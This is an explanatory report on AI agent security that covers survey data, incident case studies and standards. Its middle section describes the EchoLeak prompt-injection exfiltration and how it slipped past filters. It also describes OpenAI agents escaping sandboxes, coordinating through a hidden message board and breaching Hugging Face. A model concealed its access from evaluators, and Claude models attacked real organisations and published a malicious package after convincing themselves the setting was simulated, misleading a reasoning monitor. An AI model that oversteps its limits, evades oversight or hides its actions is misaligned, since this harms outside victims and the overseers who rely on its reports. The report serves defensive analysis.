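Sponsors can also overstate a finding when they retell it. The alliance reports that 43% of organisations use four or more agent platforms, but Zenity's *Enterprise AI Security Starts With AI Agents* describes this as "most organizations". The alliance's headline figure is that 53% of organisations see agents exceed their intended permissions "occasionally or sometimes", and Zenity's page adds that only 8% say this never happens. The remaining 39% must have given some other answer, so the true share that has seen it could be well above 53%. Mascellino (2026), in *65% of Enterprises Have Seen AI Agents Act Out of Scope*, reports a similar finding from another survey, by the research firm EMA.

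Such a violation may or may not be a security incident. In Zenity's examples, a purchasing agent that was supposed to research suppliers sent one a real request for a quote, and a support agent that was supposed to look up records began changing them. The quote request might cause mild embarrassment, but the changed records could affect many customers.

### How precise the figures are

A small sample adds further uncertainty. If VentureBeat had chosen its 107 organisations at random, the usual formula for a 95% margin of error would give:

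1.96 × √(0.54 × 0.46 ÷ 107) ≈ 0.094

The margin of error is about 9 points either way, so a result of 54% could reflect a true rate anywhere from about 45% to 63%. The Cloud Security Alliance's result of 47%, from 445 respondents, has a margin of about 5 points. The gap between the two results could therefore be due to chance.

But the respondents were not a random sample. VentureBeat acknowledges that they chose to take part and that mid-sized companies are over-represented. An organisation that has just had an incident may be more willing to answer questions about agent security, or more reluctant to admit what happened. The formula can't correct for these biases, so the real uncertainty is larger than 9 points.

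The same problem affects the most interesting result in VentureBeat's survey, which links shared credentials to incidents. Incidents or near-misses occurred at 47 of the 74 organisations whose agents shared credentials (63.5%) and at 9 of the 22 that gave every agent its own identity (40.9%). This 23-point difference narrowly misses statistical significance by the usual test, since its 95% confidence interval runs from about −1 to 46 points, though VentureBeat writes that it "suggests significance".

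Even a larger sample would not show that separate identities prevent incidents, because organisations with many agents have more chances both to share credentials somewhere and to have something go wrong. VentureBeat calls the result an association and notes that the gap is concentrated among mid-sized companies. The question still deserves proper study, because direct evidence on whether any of these defences reduces incidents is scarce. Sanmi Koyejo, who leads Stanford's Trustworthy AI Research Lab, told Help Net Security that no large long-term studies had compared incident rates between organisations that adopt specific technical controls and those that rely on general governance. He considers the field too young for such a comparison. His admission that this evidence is missing is more credible because he co-founded a company that sells AI security and so has an interest in technical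 controls.

Respondents to NeuralTrust's survey may have used the word "agent" loosely. Only 14% of the 164 respondents (about 23) had agents in production, yet 19.5% (about 32) reported an agent-related incident. Some incidents must therefore have happened during trials, or involved software that the respondent called an agent in one answer but not in another. NeuralTrust's summary states that 72% of organisations had deployed or were scaling agents, but the survey's detailed results do not support that figure.

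### Whether organisations limit risk by limiting autonomy

An organisation can also limit risk by giving agents less to do. *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025), an independent study of how companies build agents, found that teams make agents reliable through the design of the whole system, not through advances in algorithms. This is consistent with companies fitting agents into controlled processes instead of waiting for better models. The study drew on 20 in-depth interviews and a survey of 306 practitioners, 86 of whom had worked on deployed agents.

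Making an agent more reliable does not necessarily make it more secure. A team may restrict an agent to a few predictable steps because it makes fewer mistakes that way. This could also limit the harm an attacker can do, but only if the agent's permissions are equally narrow. If an agent follows a fixed five-step process but has an administrator's password, an attacker who hijacks it could still misuse that password.

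The evidence that organisations supervise agents is stronger than the evidence that they keep tasks short. In the survey for Token Security, organisations that kept some form of human review outnumbered those that allowed full autonomy by six to one. Many organisations in NeuralTrust's 2025 survey had also kept agents out of live work, with 40% still running trials and 46% not yet started. That caution appears to be fading. By early summer 2026, 46% of the developers at large US companies surveyed by 1Password ran agents in production, although this group is probably ahead of most organisations.

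Supervision is weaker when an agent leaves its assigned task. In the survey for Token Security, 38% of organisations require a person's approval in that situation, 24% require a log entry, and only 11% block the action automatically. Most therefore depend on someone noticing the problem and making the right decision, although 66% of respondents said they had set boundaries for their agents.

Keeping a task short also does little good if the agent keeps its access afterwards. Only 21% of organisations in the same survey had a formal process for retiring agents they no longer needed, so old agents could keep their permissions and credentials. A network administrator in 1Password's survey described a related failure, in which an agent caused a major outage by using an expired credential. The company took a long time to find the cause because it kept almost no records of what its non-human accounts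 did.

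## What have incidents shown?

Surveys of security incidents rarely record which defence failed. Accounts of individual cases can show this if they report what the agent could access and what it did. The five cases below differ in who caused the incident and whether anyone was harmed.

| Case | What happened | Known victims |
|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak, 2025 | Researchers showed that an email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot leak data | None |
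| OpenClaw, early 2026 | Researchers found installations exposed to the internet | None named |
| Hugging Face, July 2026 | OpenAI's agents broke in during a hacking test | Hugging Face and several other services |
| Anthropic's evaluations, 2026 | Claude models attacked real organisations during hacking tests | Three organisations in the first disclosure, with a further incident found later |
| A malicious software package, 2026 | In one of those tests, Claude published malware in a public registry | 15 systems ran it, including a security company's |

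### EchoLeak and an incomplete allowlist

In January 2025, researchers at Aim Security found that a single email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant built into Microsoft's office software, leak an organisation's data. They named the flaw EchoLeak. Copilot could read every email and file its user could open, as Reddy and Gujral explain in *EchoLeak* (2025). The attacker only had to send a message and wait for the user to ask a question that led Copilot to retrieve it. Instructions hidden in the message then made Copilot put sensitive information into a web address in its answer. The user's software opened that address automatically to load an image, which sent the information to the attacker.

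Three controls should have prevented this. A classifier for prompt injection missed the email because it looked like an ordinary business request to its recipient. A filter that removed outside links from Copilot's answers didn't recognise one way of writing them. The user's browser loaded images only from approved domains, but one of those domains belonged to a Microsoft service that could fetch other addresses on request. The last two controls were deterministic, and they failed because their rules left gaps. Claude Cowork's allowlist had a similar gap, which let a hijacked agent upload files to an attacker's account.

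Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025, before the public disclosure in June, and customers did not need to do anything. The company reported no known attacks on customers. Reddy and Gujral say the patches reportedly included options to restrict Copilot's external communications in some contexts. Microsoft rated the flaw 9.3 out of 10 for severity, while the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026).

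Reddy and Gujral go too far in calling EchoLeak the first known case of prompt injection causing concrete data theft from a production system, because the only known theft was the researchers' own demonstration. EchoLeak also wasn't the first such flaw in Copilot. *Trust No AI* (2024) describes one from February 2024 in which Copilot searched the user's inbox and hid what it found in a link. The user had to click that link, whereas EchoLeak needed no click.

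A similar demonstration, ShadowLeak, targeted ChatGPT's Deep Research agent when a user had connected it to Gmail. The stolen data left from ChatGPT's servers, so a company monitoring its employees' browsers and computers might not have noticed. Researchers reported the flaw in June 2025, and it was fixed in early August. There is no public evidence of victims in this case either.

Writers on agent security often fail to distinguish demonstrations from real attacks. Chu introduces three "production incidents", but describes each as something an attack can do and names no affected organisation. Chu also cites two real events as confirmation that attackers are exploiting agents: an espionage campaign in which attackers used AI as a hacking tool, and a vulnerability in a browser extension. Neither is a clear case of an outsider hijacking an organisation's own agent and causing harm.

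### OpenClaw on users' own machines

OpenClaw is an open-source agent that launched in November 2025 and spread quickly. It runs on the user's computer with elevated privileges and can control the command line, files, email, calendar and browser. TechTarget's *How to fix cybersecurity's agentic AI identity crisis* reports that it had no sandbox by default and regularly fetched updates from outside sources.

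Researchers scanned the internet for OpenClaw installations and found exposed administration pages, leaked API keys, OAuth tokens, and conversation histories stored as plain text. An attacker who found one of these might not need prompt injection. Exposed administration pages are an old security problem, but these led to agents with access to much of their owners' digital lives.

TechTarget doesn't report how many installations were exposed or what OpenClaw's developers changed. It also names nobody who lost data, so the case is evidence of exposure rather than theft. TechTarget advises organisations to use the familiar combination of isolation, least privilege and egress control.

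Microsoft could protect every Copilot customer with a single fix to its servers. When people install software themselves, each user or employer has to secure their own copy. That is difficult for the many organisations that have discovered agents they didn't know they had.

### The breach of Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets, while OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. In the test, called ExploitGym, an agent has to exploit a piece of software and retrieve a hidden answer. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of the activity in the break-in to a research model that the company never meant to release.

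The agents worked in sandboxes without internet access, but OpenAI let them install software through a package service that it hosted. The service could reach the internet. The agents exploited flaws in it, including some previously unknown ones, to send their own requests through it. They also used it to leave messages for one another, although they were supposed to work separately.

| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What OpenAI did |
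|---|---|---|
| May | Left a first message on 12 May and reached the internet on 26 May | One team noticed messages and forbidden internet access late in the month |
| 26 June | Gained administrator access to the package service | |
| 4–5 July | Overloaded the service and caused an outage | Opened a security incident and removed exposed credentials |
| 8 July | Regained internet access and rebuilt their message board | Finished rebuilding the service |
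| 10–12 July | Found exposed Hugging Face credentials and broke into its systems | |
| 13–19 July | Gained administrator access to an OpenAI research cluster | Received a security alert on 19 July and began stopping the tests |
| 20–21 July | | Connected the activity to Hugging Face, notified the company and disclosed its role |

OpenAI's first repair fixed the outage but not its cause. Rebuilding the service erased the agents' messages, but the leaders handling the incident didn't know the message board existed or understand its significance. The agents were back the day the rebuild finished. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several such warning signs that OpenAI missed or failed to act on.

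Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, before OpenAI knew that its agents were responsible. According to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), OpenAI learned this when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials and found that Hugging Face had already revoked them.

Roughly 700 agents were involved, and they ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production workers, according to Tom's Guide's *AI agents are going rogue*. OpenAI confirms that the agents took full control of one server, obtained limited private data and gained credentials for the company's messaging platform. Some agents running GPT-5.6 Sol also copied private evaluation data into a public dataset. OpenAI reports no effect on its own customers' data. In August, Fortune (2026) reported that the agents had also hacked four other services, which OpenAI did not name.

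No attacker had hijacked these agents. They were trying to complete their tasks, many of which may have been impossible. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved before the incident. Tasks from this unsolved group made up 93% of those the agents discussed on the message board. Most of the agents had already got the hidden answer by cheating, but they kept attacking Hugging Face because they believed the scoring software would also check how they had found it. OpenAI's version of the software didn't check this, so the break-in couldn't have improved their scores.

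The agents also accepted authority from one another. One recognised that it shouldn't run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems and paused. Another then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first treated the message as authorisation. Other agents saw the same message board and refused to take part. Training had evidently taught some of them to stop, but one agent's refusal didn't prevent the others from continuing.

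OpenAI had not applied its usual safeguards to the test. In a later experiment, adding ChatGPT's normal harness and system prompt reduced the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure more than 100-fold. The company believes that its current monitors, which read a model's written reasoning, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. That estimate may be too favourable, because OpenAI had improved the monitors using what it learned from the incident. Alerts also help only if someone acts on them, and nobody had stopped the agents after the warnings in May.

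The AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research published an independent 91-page analysis. OpenAI asked them to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune (2026). Their review therefore did not cover the missed warnings in May and June or most of the later attack on OpenAI's own systems.

### OpenAI's repairs and its second pause

OpenAI paused the use of frontier models in research clusters wherever the models could run code or use tools with internet access. It then restored each kind of work separately after checking whether it was safe. It also paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release for two weeks, and kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer.

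The company redesigned its networks so that one compromised service should no longer give an agent access to the internet or other internal systems. For models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, it now requires monitoring of written reasoning in all training and evaluation that involves tools. After an alert of the highest severity, staff must pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

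Despite these changes, a research model used a configuration error in September to gain limited internet access and reach an outside chatbot. OpenAI again stopped training its most capable models, this time for 11 days, and resumed on 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

During the pause, OpenAI set teams of agents to attack its research environments. It had kept a few outside connections after the July breach for logging, authentication and performance data. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports that the agents found flaws in almost all of these services, and that the flaws gave them some internet access. OpenAI repaired the flaws and now trains its frontier models without internet access. It reported finding no route that agents could trivially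 exploit while hiding from its monitors. NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* reports that METR and Redwood also found several new vulnerabilities.

OpenAI searched its records for other incidents. By early October it had notified more than 100 organisations and was analysing about 50 petabytes of data, according to IANS's *OpenAI alerts over 100 organisations of AI agent incidents* (2026). It still considered the Hugging Face incident the most severe.

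Some other cases are more relevant to ordinary organisations because they began with a search for information rather than a hacking exercise. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) describes agents that found developer keys for Department of Education data but gathered only public information. Other agents copied public information from the Securities and Exchange Commission and posted it elsewhere without being instructed to.

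Financiarul's *OpenAI raportează patru incidente cu agenți AI* describes more serious cases from June. A model assigned to find public information entered an organisation's internal system and downloaded 147,451 rows of non-public data. It kept its access after its changes to the system were undone, and did not tell its evaluators what it had done. Another model found a cryptocurrency wallet online and made a payment from it. A third downloaded 24 years of data on hospital beds from a government site that had initially blocked its request. The model assigned to check the third model's work did not consistently flag the unauthorised behaviour.

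The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, found that OpenAI's agents had made unauthorised test edits to articles, though readers never saw the edits. The agents' millions of automated requests may also have caused an outage in May, according to Infostart's *A Wikipédiát is megfúrták az OpenAI elszabadult ügynökei, belepiszkáltak ebbe-abba* (2026). An agent can therefore harm an outside organisation just by sending it too much traffic.

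### Anthropic's review of its own tests

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to check whether its own models had reached the internet during hacking tests. It reviewed 141,006 runs and found that Claude models had broken into three organisations (*Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, 2026). The tests came from an outside company, Irregular. Claude was told in the prompts that it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. Unlike OpenAI's agents, Claude didn't have to break out of a sandbox to reach the internet.

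In the first case, a real company shared a name with the test's fictional target. Across four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 extracted credentials and gained access to a database with several hundred rows of live data. It identified the company as real but continued. In another case, an unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it identified the target as unrelated to the exercise.

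Anthropic initially described these incidents as closer to operational failures than failures of the models' training. It revised that view in a follow-up assessment, concluding that the models had interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing and had pursued their task recklessly. When researchers reran the research model from points in its attack, it carried on in most of the new runs, so it may have stopped the first time by luck.

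The assessment also disclosed a fourth incident, from January 2026, which the first search had missed. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious. METR agreed to investigate all four independently, with access to staff and transcripts. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR's November report on Anthropic is separate from that investigation and covers how AI speeds up the company's research.

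### A malicious package published by an agent

In the remaining case from July, the agent carried out an attack through the software supply chain by publishing a malicious package that other organisations' systems installed. Organisations usually worry that an attacker will compromise a package or tool that their own agent uses.

During a test, Claude Mythos 5 found setup instructions that named a software package that did not exist. It published a malicious package under that name on PyPI, the public registry from which most Python software comes. To do this, it created an email account and registered with the site, after failing to get money for a phone number. The package was available for about an hour, and 15 real systems ran it. One was a security company's malware scanner, and Claude collected credentials from it and used them to get into the company's database.

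Several controls were missing or inadequate. Restricting outbound traffic from the test environment would have prevented Claude from reaching the registry. Anthropic believes the security company's scanner treated packages from PyPI as safe to install. The scanner also held credentials that worked elsewhere. PyPI automatically detected and removed the package, but only after other systems had run it. A company whose coding agent installs software faces the same danger from packages that people write. It can reduce the risk by allowing only approved packages and keeping useful credentials out of the places where new software runs.

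Early in the run, Mythos 5 recognised that publishing the package would be a real attack if the internet was real, but it then convinced itself that everything was a simulation. When Anthropic later showed other copies of the model the same evidence piece by piece, without the earlier context, they were much more likely to recognise that the system was real. In the original run, making the evidence clearer did not meaningfully change the model's behaviour until the evidence was unambiguous.

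When Anthropic tested its defences on the three July cases, the classifiers that ship with Claude Fable 5 would have blocked all of them, and Claude Code's auto mode would have blocked two. But a new monitor that reads the model's written reasoning missed the package attack because it was misled by the model's reasoning that the setting was simulated. Auto mode's classifier doesn't see the agent's explanations, so they can't mislead it. OpenAI's monitors also read written reasoning, and they may work best on agents that write openly about what they are doing, as those on the message board did.

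### Stricter rules for tests

In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic acknowledges that it had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. It paused outside hacking tests of unreleased models, briefly paused its own, and paused higher-risk training environments for several weeks. It also moved high-risk internal tests to stronger sandboxes and added a classifier that blocks attempts to escape, ends the task and alerts a person.

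Outside testers who use unreleased models with reduced safeguards must now follow new practices. Their sandboxes should have no internet access by default, and they should verify this before every evaluation. They should also confirm that each task can be solved, since an agent given an impossible task is more likely to look elsewhere for a solution. Prompts should state limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", rather than as claims about the environment that might be false. Monitoring should run throughout and stop any test that goes outside its scope.

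Newer models behave better but are still unreliable. In a simulated version of the package case, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. In a separate test, the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access and the model took unauthorised actions online, so a faulty sandbox was not always the cause.

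Irregular's configuration errors also affected other developers. OpenAI reported that its models had reached the internet in one of Irregular's tests, where the fictional target again shared a name with a real domain. Meta traced a breach by one of its models to a configuration error by Irregular. An organisation that buys a test environment, or any other place to run an agent, needs to check for itself that the environment is closed.

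The law firm Lowenstein cautioned after the July disclosures that two companies' reports did not establish an industry pattern. By October, Google and Meta had also acknowledged incidents. That strengthens the evidence for a pattern among AI developers, but most of the incidents happened during tests and training runs, often without the safeguards that customers receive.

### Successes and failures that nobody sees

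Incident reports are weak evidence of how often defences succeed, because an attack that a sandbox stops rarely becomes public. Even Anthropic's unusually complete figures aren't enough to calculate a success rate. Agents broke into real organisations in six of the 141,006 runs in its first review, or about one in 23,500. Defences did not necessarily stop the others, since many agents may have solved the task or given up without looking beyond the test.

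The number of unreported incidents is equally uncertain. The two victims Anthropic had reached by the end of July had not noticed the intrusions. By October, OpenAI's public list had grown to 19 incidents. Most were from May or June, and the company had typically identified or published them months later. The office of US Representative Casar complained in a letter to Anthropic that the earliest known incident had gone undetected for about three months. The January case, which Anthropic found in August, went undetected for about seven months.

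Both companies could search detailed records of what their agents had done, but many organisations can't audit everything their agents do and so couldn't run a similar search. The best-documented cases also come from developers testing their own models, while most organisations' defences are meant to stop outsiders from hijacking an agent while it is in use. None of these five cases includes a confirmed victim of such an attack. Successful attacks may be rare, or victims may not notice or disclose them.

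## What do standards, auditors and governments ask for?

Most of the documents on securing agents are voluntary. A company faces no penalty for ignoring official guidance or an industry list, though it may lose customers who want to see a certificate. Many of the documents are also unfinished, including most of NIST's detailed work on agents as of December 2026.

### Laws and contracts

The law usually treats an agent according to its use. According to a summary by Fini, which sells customer-service agents, obligations under the EU's AI Act depend on a system's risk class and can include a conformity assessment, technical documentation and registration. Developers of high-risk systems must also provide an appropriate level of cybersecurity. An agent that screens job applicants would count as high-risk, while one that tidies a programmer's files would not. The high-risk duties do not apply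 yet, because an amendment in July 2026 postponed them to December 2027 and August 2028.

CCIA, a trade association for technology companies, argues that US consumer-protection law already provides a baseline, since it covers unfair and deceptive practices and regulators have applied it to data security. That law lets a regulator act after a company has failed its customers, but it doesn't specify which controls the company's agents need.

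A contract can turn a voluntary standard into a requirement. Zeltser, a security executive, thinks vendors would have the clearest reason to seek certification under AIUC-1, a standard for agents, if buyers asked for it. CCIA wants the US government to use its purchasing power to promote products that are secure by design. This could spread good practice without a new law, but it would mainly affect companies that sell to the government.

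### Joint guidance from six agencies

The Australian Cyber Security Centre and five partner agencies give the strictest official advice in their joint guidance, *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, which CISA (2026), the US cybersecurity agency, announced on 1 May. They advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, and never to give them broad or unrestricted access. They also suggest considering whether a repetitive task needs an agent at all, since dropping or simplifying the task may be safer.

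The agencies want each agent to have its own cryptographic identity, listed in a registry, and systems to refuse any unlisted agent. Credentials should expire when the job ends. Agents should use only approved versions of approved tools, and should have no write access to logs. An agent's request to delete a log should require a person's approval. The people who design or operate the system, not the agent, should decide when approval is necessary. Organisations should start with little access and autonomy, and widen both only as continuous evaluation supports it.

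The agencies advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk tasks, but some of their guidance covers riskier uses, which they appear to expect. They observe that agents already support critical infrastructure and defence, and they recommend that several agents agree before a moderately risky action and that a person also approve a high-stakes one. The guidance lists more than 100 recommended practices with little help in choosing between them, which makes it hard for a small security team to use.

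### NIST's planned overlays and identity guide

NIST, which is not a regulator, began its *AI Agent Standards Initiative* in February 2026. The initiative consists of voluntary guidelines to inform standards written by industry, support for open protocols, and research on agent authentication and security testing.

The most specific controls should eventually come from NIST's overlays. An overlay selects and adapts controls for a particular kind of system from SP 800-53, NIST's large catalogue of security controls, which US federal agencies use for their own systems. NIST proposed five overlays for AI in August 2025, including one for single agents and one for systems of several agents. In early December 2026, NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS* still listed the two agent overlays as proposed use cases. Only the overlay for predictive AI had even an outline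 to download.

The "super intelligence" (SI) in that title means artificial intelligence. An executive order of 29 September 2026 requires US agencies to use "super intelligence" instead, so NIST's recent documents call ordinary AI agents "SI agents".

NIST's work on agent identity is further along. It began with *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026), a concept paper in which NIST asked whether a practical demonstration would be useful. In August, NIST drew on the replies to argue that many of the identity problems with agents have existed in identity systems for decades.

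In October, NIST published ten design principles, which Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* summarises. Each agent should have an identity distinct from the people and systems it works for, and investigators should be able to trace it to whoever launched it. Its access should be minimal, temporary and revocable. People should become involved as the stakes rise, and the agent should not be able to alter the record of its actions. Another principle separates what an agent may do from what it decides to try, so that a prompt injection can't expand its permissions.

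NIST acknowledges that current standards and technology don't fully meet every principle. It plans to test them in demonstrations and then publish a practice guide with example systems built from commercial products. In mid-November, NIST's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* still listed the project as "Soliciting Comments". Organisations can adopt the principles now, but they must work out for themselves how to apply them, partly using draft protocols.

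In December 2025, NIST published a preliminary draft of the Cyber AI Profile, its broader framework for AI and cybersecurity. According to Mondaq's *NIST Issues Preliminary Draft Of Cyber AI Profile*, the draft covers securing AI systems, using AI for defence and resisting attackers who use AI. It deliberately leaves "AI" undefined, so it applies to far more than agents.

### A definition for incidents without an attacker

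On 16 October 2026, NIST, the NSA and CISA published ten voluntary practices for handling incidents that occur while developers train or test highly capable agents. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* calls them the first government effort on the risks of agents, but the earlier joint guidance had come out five months before.

The main new concept is the "SI control incident", in which an agent takes significant actions that it was not instructed to take and that break the operator's rules on task scope or human oversight. The agent is the source of the harm, whereas in an ordinary cybersecurity incident a system is the target. This partly fills the gap that Anthropic had criticised in the standard US definition, which depends on someone acting without lawful authority. The invoice agent's contract renewal might now count as an incident, since the agencies' examples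 include unauthorised financial transactions.

The practices resemble the repairs OpenAI made after the Hugging Face breach. Developers should give agents the least privilege they need, run them on single-use infrastructure, and route network traffic through a monitored gateway with a strict allowlist. They should block ways for an agent to keep running or regain access later, and design these controls assuming that agents will frequently find and exploit mistakes in them.

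The definition excludes prompt injection, because the agencies count an attacker's instructions as instructions. An executive of the security company Mitiga criticises this exclusion in TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*. A hijacking would still fall under the ordinary definition of an incident, since it involves an attacker. But responders may not know at first whether an agent was hijacked or went wrong on its own, so they need one plan that works for both.

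The executive's more serious criticism is that the agencies recommend monitoring the model, the harness, the machine and the network, but not the tokens and accounts an agent uses to act on other companies' systems. Records of that access are often the only evidence a victim has. OpenAI notified Australia 84 days after one breach, and Google took roughly four months to confirm another. A victim that keeps access logs for only 60 days would no longer have the relevant ones by then. Mitiga sells incident-response services, but these delays support the advice to keep such logs for longer.

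NIST plans further guidance for organisations that use agents. It intends to update its main incident-response guide, possibly with one part on attacks and another on misuse, malfunctions and unintended actions, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*. Participants in the workshop behind the plan warned that agents may fail faster than people can respond.

### OWASP's list of risks

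OWASP (2025), a non-profit known for its lists of common software weaknesses, released its Top 10 for Agentic Applications on 9 December 2025. The first entry is goal hijacking, which includes indirect prompt injection. The list also covers supply chain weaknesses, unexpected code execution, poisoned memory, insecure communication between agents and the exploitation of people's trust in agents, according to FINOS's *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*. Palo Alto Networks' *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications 2026 Is Here* adds tool misuse and the abuse of identity and privilege to these entries.

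OWASP presents the list as a response to incidents and says hidden prompts turned copilots into "silent exfiltration engines". EchoLeak fits that description, but researchers staged the only known theft in that case. The list is better read as expert judgement about which risks matter than as a ranking by measured harm.

The list also introduces the principle of least agency. Aikido, which sells security software, explains it as giving an agent only the autonomy it needs for safe, bounded tasks. Least agency adds a limit on autonomy to the limit that least privilege places on access. For example, two agents might both have permission to issue refunds, but one issues them alone while the other only proposes them. Under least agency, an organisation would choose the second unless the job required the first.

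A list of risks gives security teams a shared vocabulary and a starting point for threat modelling, but it isn't a test that an agent can pass or fail. Palo Alto Networks matches its product to several of the listed risks, which shows what the product is meant to address but not how well it works.

### What an AIUC-1 audit tests

AIUC-1 sets requirements that an agent can fail. Resilient Cyber, a newsletter whose author belongs to the consortium behind the standard, reports more than 50 safeguards across data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability and effects on society. *Is Your AI Agent Ready for AIUC-1?*, a page promoting a testing tool, lists resistance to adversarial attacks, input filtering and restrictions on unsafe tool calls among the requirements.

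According to the audit firm Schellman, certification has three stages. AIUC, which runs the scheme, first helps the applicant fix gaps in its policies and software. AIUC then tests the agent with attacks and difficult cases, looking for prompt injection, leaked data, unsafe tool calls, invented answers and harmful output. Finally, an independent auditor examines the evidence and decides whether the agent meets the standard. BSI's *AIUC Agentic AI Certification* describes BSI's part as an audit of the applicant's governance, policies and operational controls.

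ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from 2023, applies to the organisation rather than the agent. Auditors certify a company's management system, meaning the processes it uses to identify and handle risks from AI. Suppose a company sells an agent that answers customers' email. An ISO auditor might check whether someone is responsible for the agent's risks and reviews them regularly. An AIUC-1 tester would send the agent malicious email and see whether it leaked anything. A company could pass the ISO audit with an agent that fails the AIUC-1 test, or build an agent that resists attacks without having a reliable process for keeping it secure.

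AIUC-1 is closer to what a buyer wants to know, but its audit has limited independence. Schellman, the auditor, doesn't advise applicants, but AIUC helps them prepare and runs the tests that Schellman relies on. arc42's *AIUC-1* cautions that the standard is a commercial initiative driven by one small company.

In the podcast *AIUC-1*, representatives of AIUC and Schellman describe thousands of simulated attacks. Nasr and colleagues' results suggest that a large number of attacks is reassuring only if the tester adjusts them to the agent. A developer could tune an agent to pass the 209 tests in the testing tool for applicants without making it much harder to attack.

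AIUC requires tests every quarter, but Zeltser warns that the certificate reflects only the annual audit, and advises buyers to ask for the latest quarterly results. Test results may also no longer apply if the buyer's set-up differs from the tester's, for example if the buyer connects the certified agent to a mailbox with broader permissions.

### Insurance

AIUC ties its certificate to insurance through the insurance market Lloyd's of London. In the podcast, its representatives argue that this gives the tester a financial stake in the result. That argument is sound if the tester loses money when a certified agent causes harm, but weaker if other insurers pay the claims, because the tester would then mainly risk its reputation.

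To price this insurance accurately, insurers would need to know how often agents cause losses and how large those losses are. Adversarial tests measure how an agent responds to an attack, but not how often attackers will try or how much a successful attack would cost. Existing incident surveys are too inconsistent to provide this information.

One new attack could also lead to claims from many policyholders at once, even if each had passed its own audit. Insurers can cover house fires cheaply because most houses don't burn at the same time, but thousands of customers may run agents on the same model. Attacks can also carry over from one model to another, as they did in Gray Swan's public competition.

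### Which texts are final

The table sorts the main documents by force. The two certifiable standards become binding only when a contract requires them.

| Document | Force | Status in December 2026 | Controls relevant to agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Law | In force, with high-risk duties postponed to 2027 and 2028 | Cybersecurity for high-risk systems, but nothing specific to agents |
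| AIUC-1 | Certifiable standard | In use, with quarterly updates | Adversarial testing, input filters, limits on tool calls |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Certifiable standard | Final since 2023 | Processes for managing AI risks, not specific to agents |
| Joint guidance from six agencies | Official guidance | Final since May 2026 | Separate identities, least privilege, approved tools, human approval, protected logs |
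| Incident practices from NIST, the NSA and CISA | Official guidance | Published in October 2026 | Network allowlists, single-use infrastructure, ways to stop an agent |
| NIST's agent-identity project | Official guidance | Principles published; practice guide to come | Traceable identities, revocable access, protected records |
| NIST's two agent overlays | Official guidance | Proposed | None yet |
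| OWASP's agentic list | Industry list | Final since December 2025 | Least agency, alongside the risks it names |

### Voluntary guidance or minimum requirements

Trade associations used NIST's request for information to argue against binding rules. Cybersecurity Dive reports that more than 930 organisations and individuals submitted comments. TechNet, which represents technology companies, warned that early mandates could lock in today's methods before anyone knows which work best. The American Bankers Association and the Bank Policy Institute asked for voluntary guidance with practical examples that firms could adapt to their own risks.

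Recent experience with filters supports TechNet's warning. If a government had required a particular prompt-injection classifier in early 2025, it might well have chosen one that Nasr and colleagues later beat. CCIA adds that mandatory public disclosures could show attackers where a model is weak.

The best reason for minimum requirements is that weak security can harm outsiders. The Mitiga executive estimated that about half of roughly 30 incidents disclosed by four AI developers reached an outside party. Those victims had no say in how the developers secured their tests. A company that saves money on network controls may harm someone else, and voluntary guidance does little to change that incentive. Advice has also been slow to change practice, and the use of sandboxes is still limited.

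TechNet and CCIA both cite aviation as a model because its regulators set safety outcomes instead of dictating designs. But manufacturers must meet aviation's standards before they can sell an airliner, so the comparison supports flexible but mandatory requirements better than voluntary standards. CCIA itself wants the government to define "what safety outcomes are required", which puts it closer to supporters of minimum requirements than its warnings about regulation suggest.

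Nobody can yet measure those outcomes well. CCIA says evaluation methods for agents are in their infancy, and the six agencies write that gaps in current methods make reliable validation "nearly impossible". A rule that an agent must resist 99% of attacks would mean little without agreement on which attacks to use. An inspector could much more easily check whether an agent has its own identity, whether its credentials expire and whether it can alter its logs. These controls are older than AI agents, and both the joint guidance and NIST's principles include them, so requiring them would be unlikely to lock in the wrong technology.

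BSA, a software trade association, objects that fixed rules suit agents poorly because agents switch between tools and behave unpredictably. This is a good argument against prescribing each permitted action, but a weaker one against requiring credentials that expire, since these work the same way however the agent behaves.

Cost is a better objection, particularly for small developers like those whose trade association wrote to NIST. Quarterly tests and an annual audit would burden a developer with a few customers more than one with thousands. CCIA suggests that the government support open-source testing tools for smaller companies, and TechNet wants identity systems to work together so that newcomers aren't locked out.

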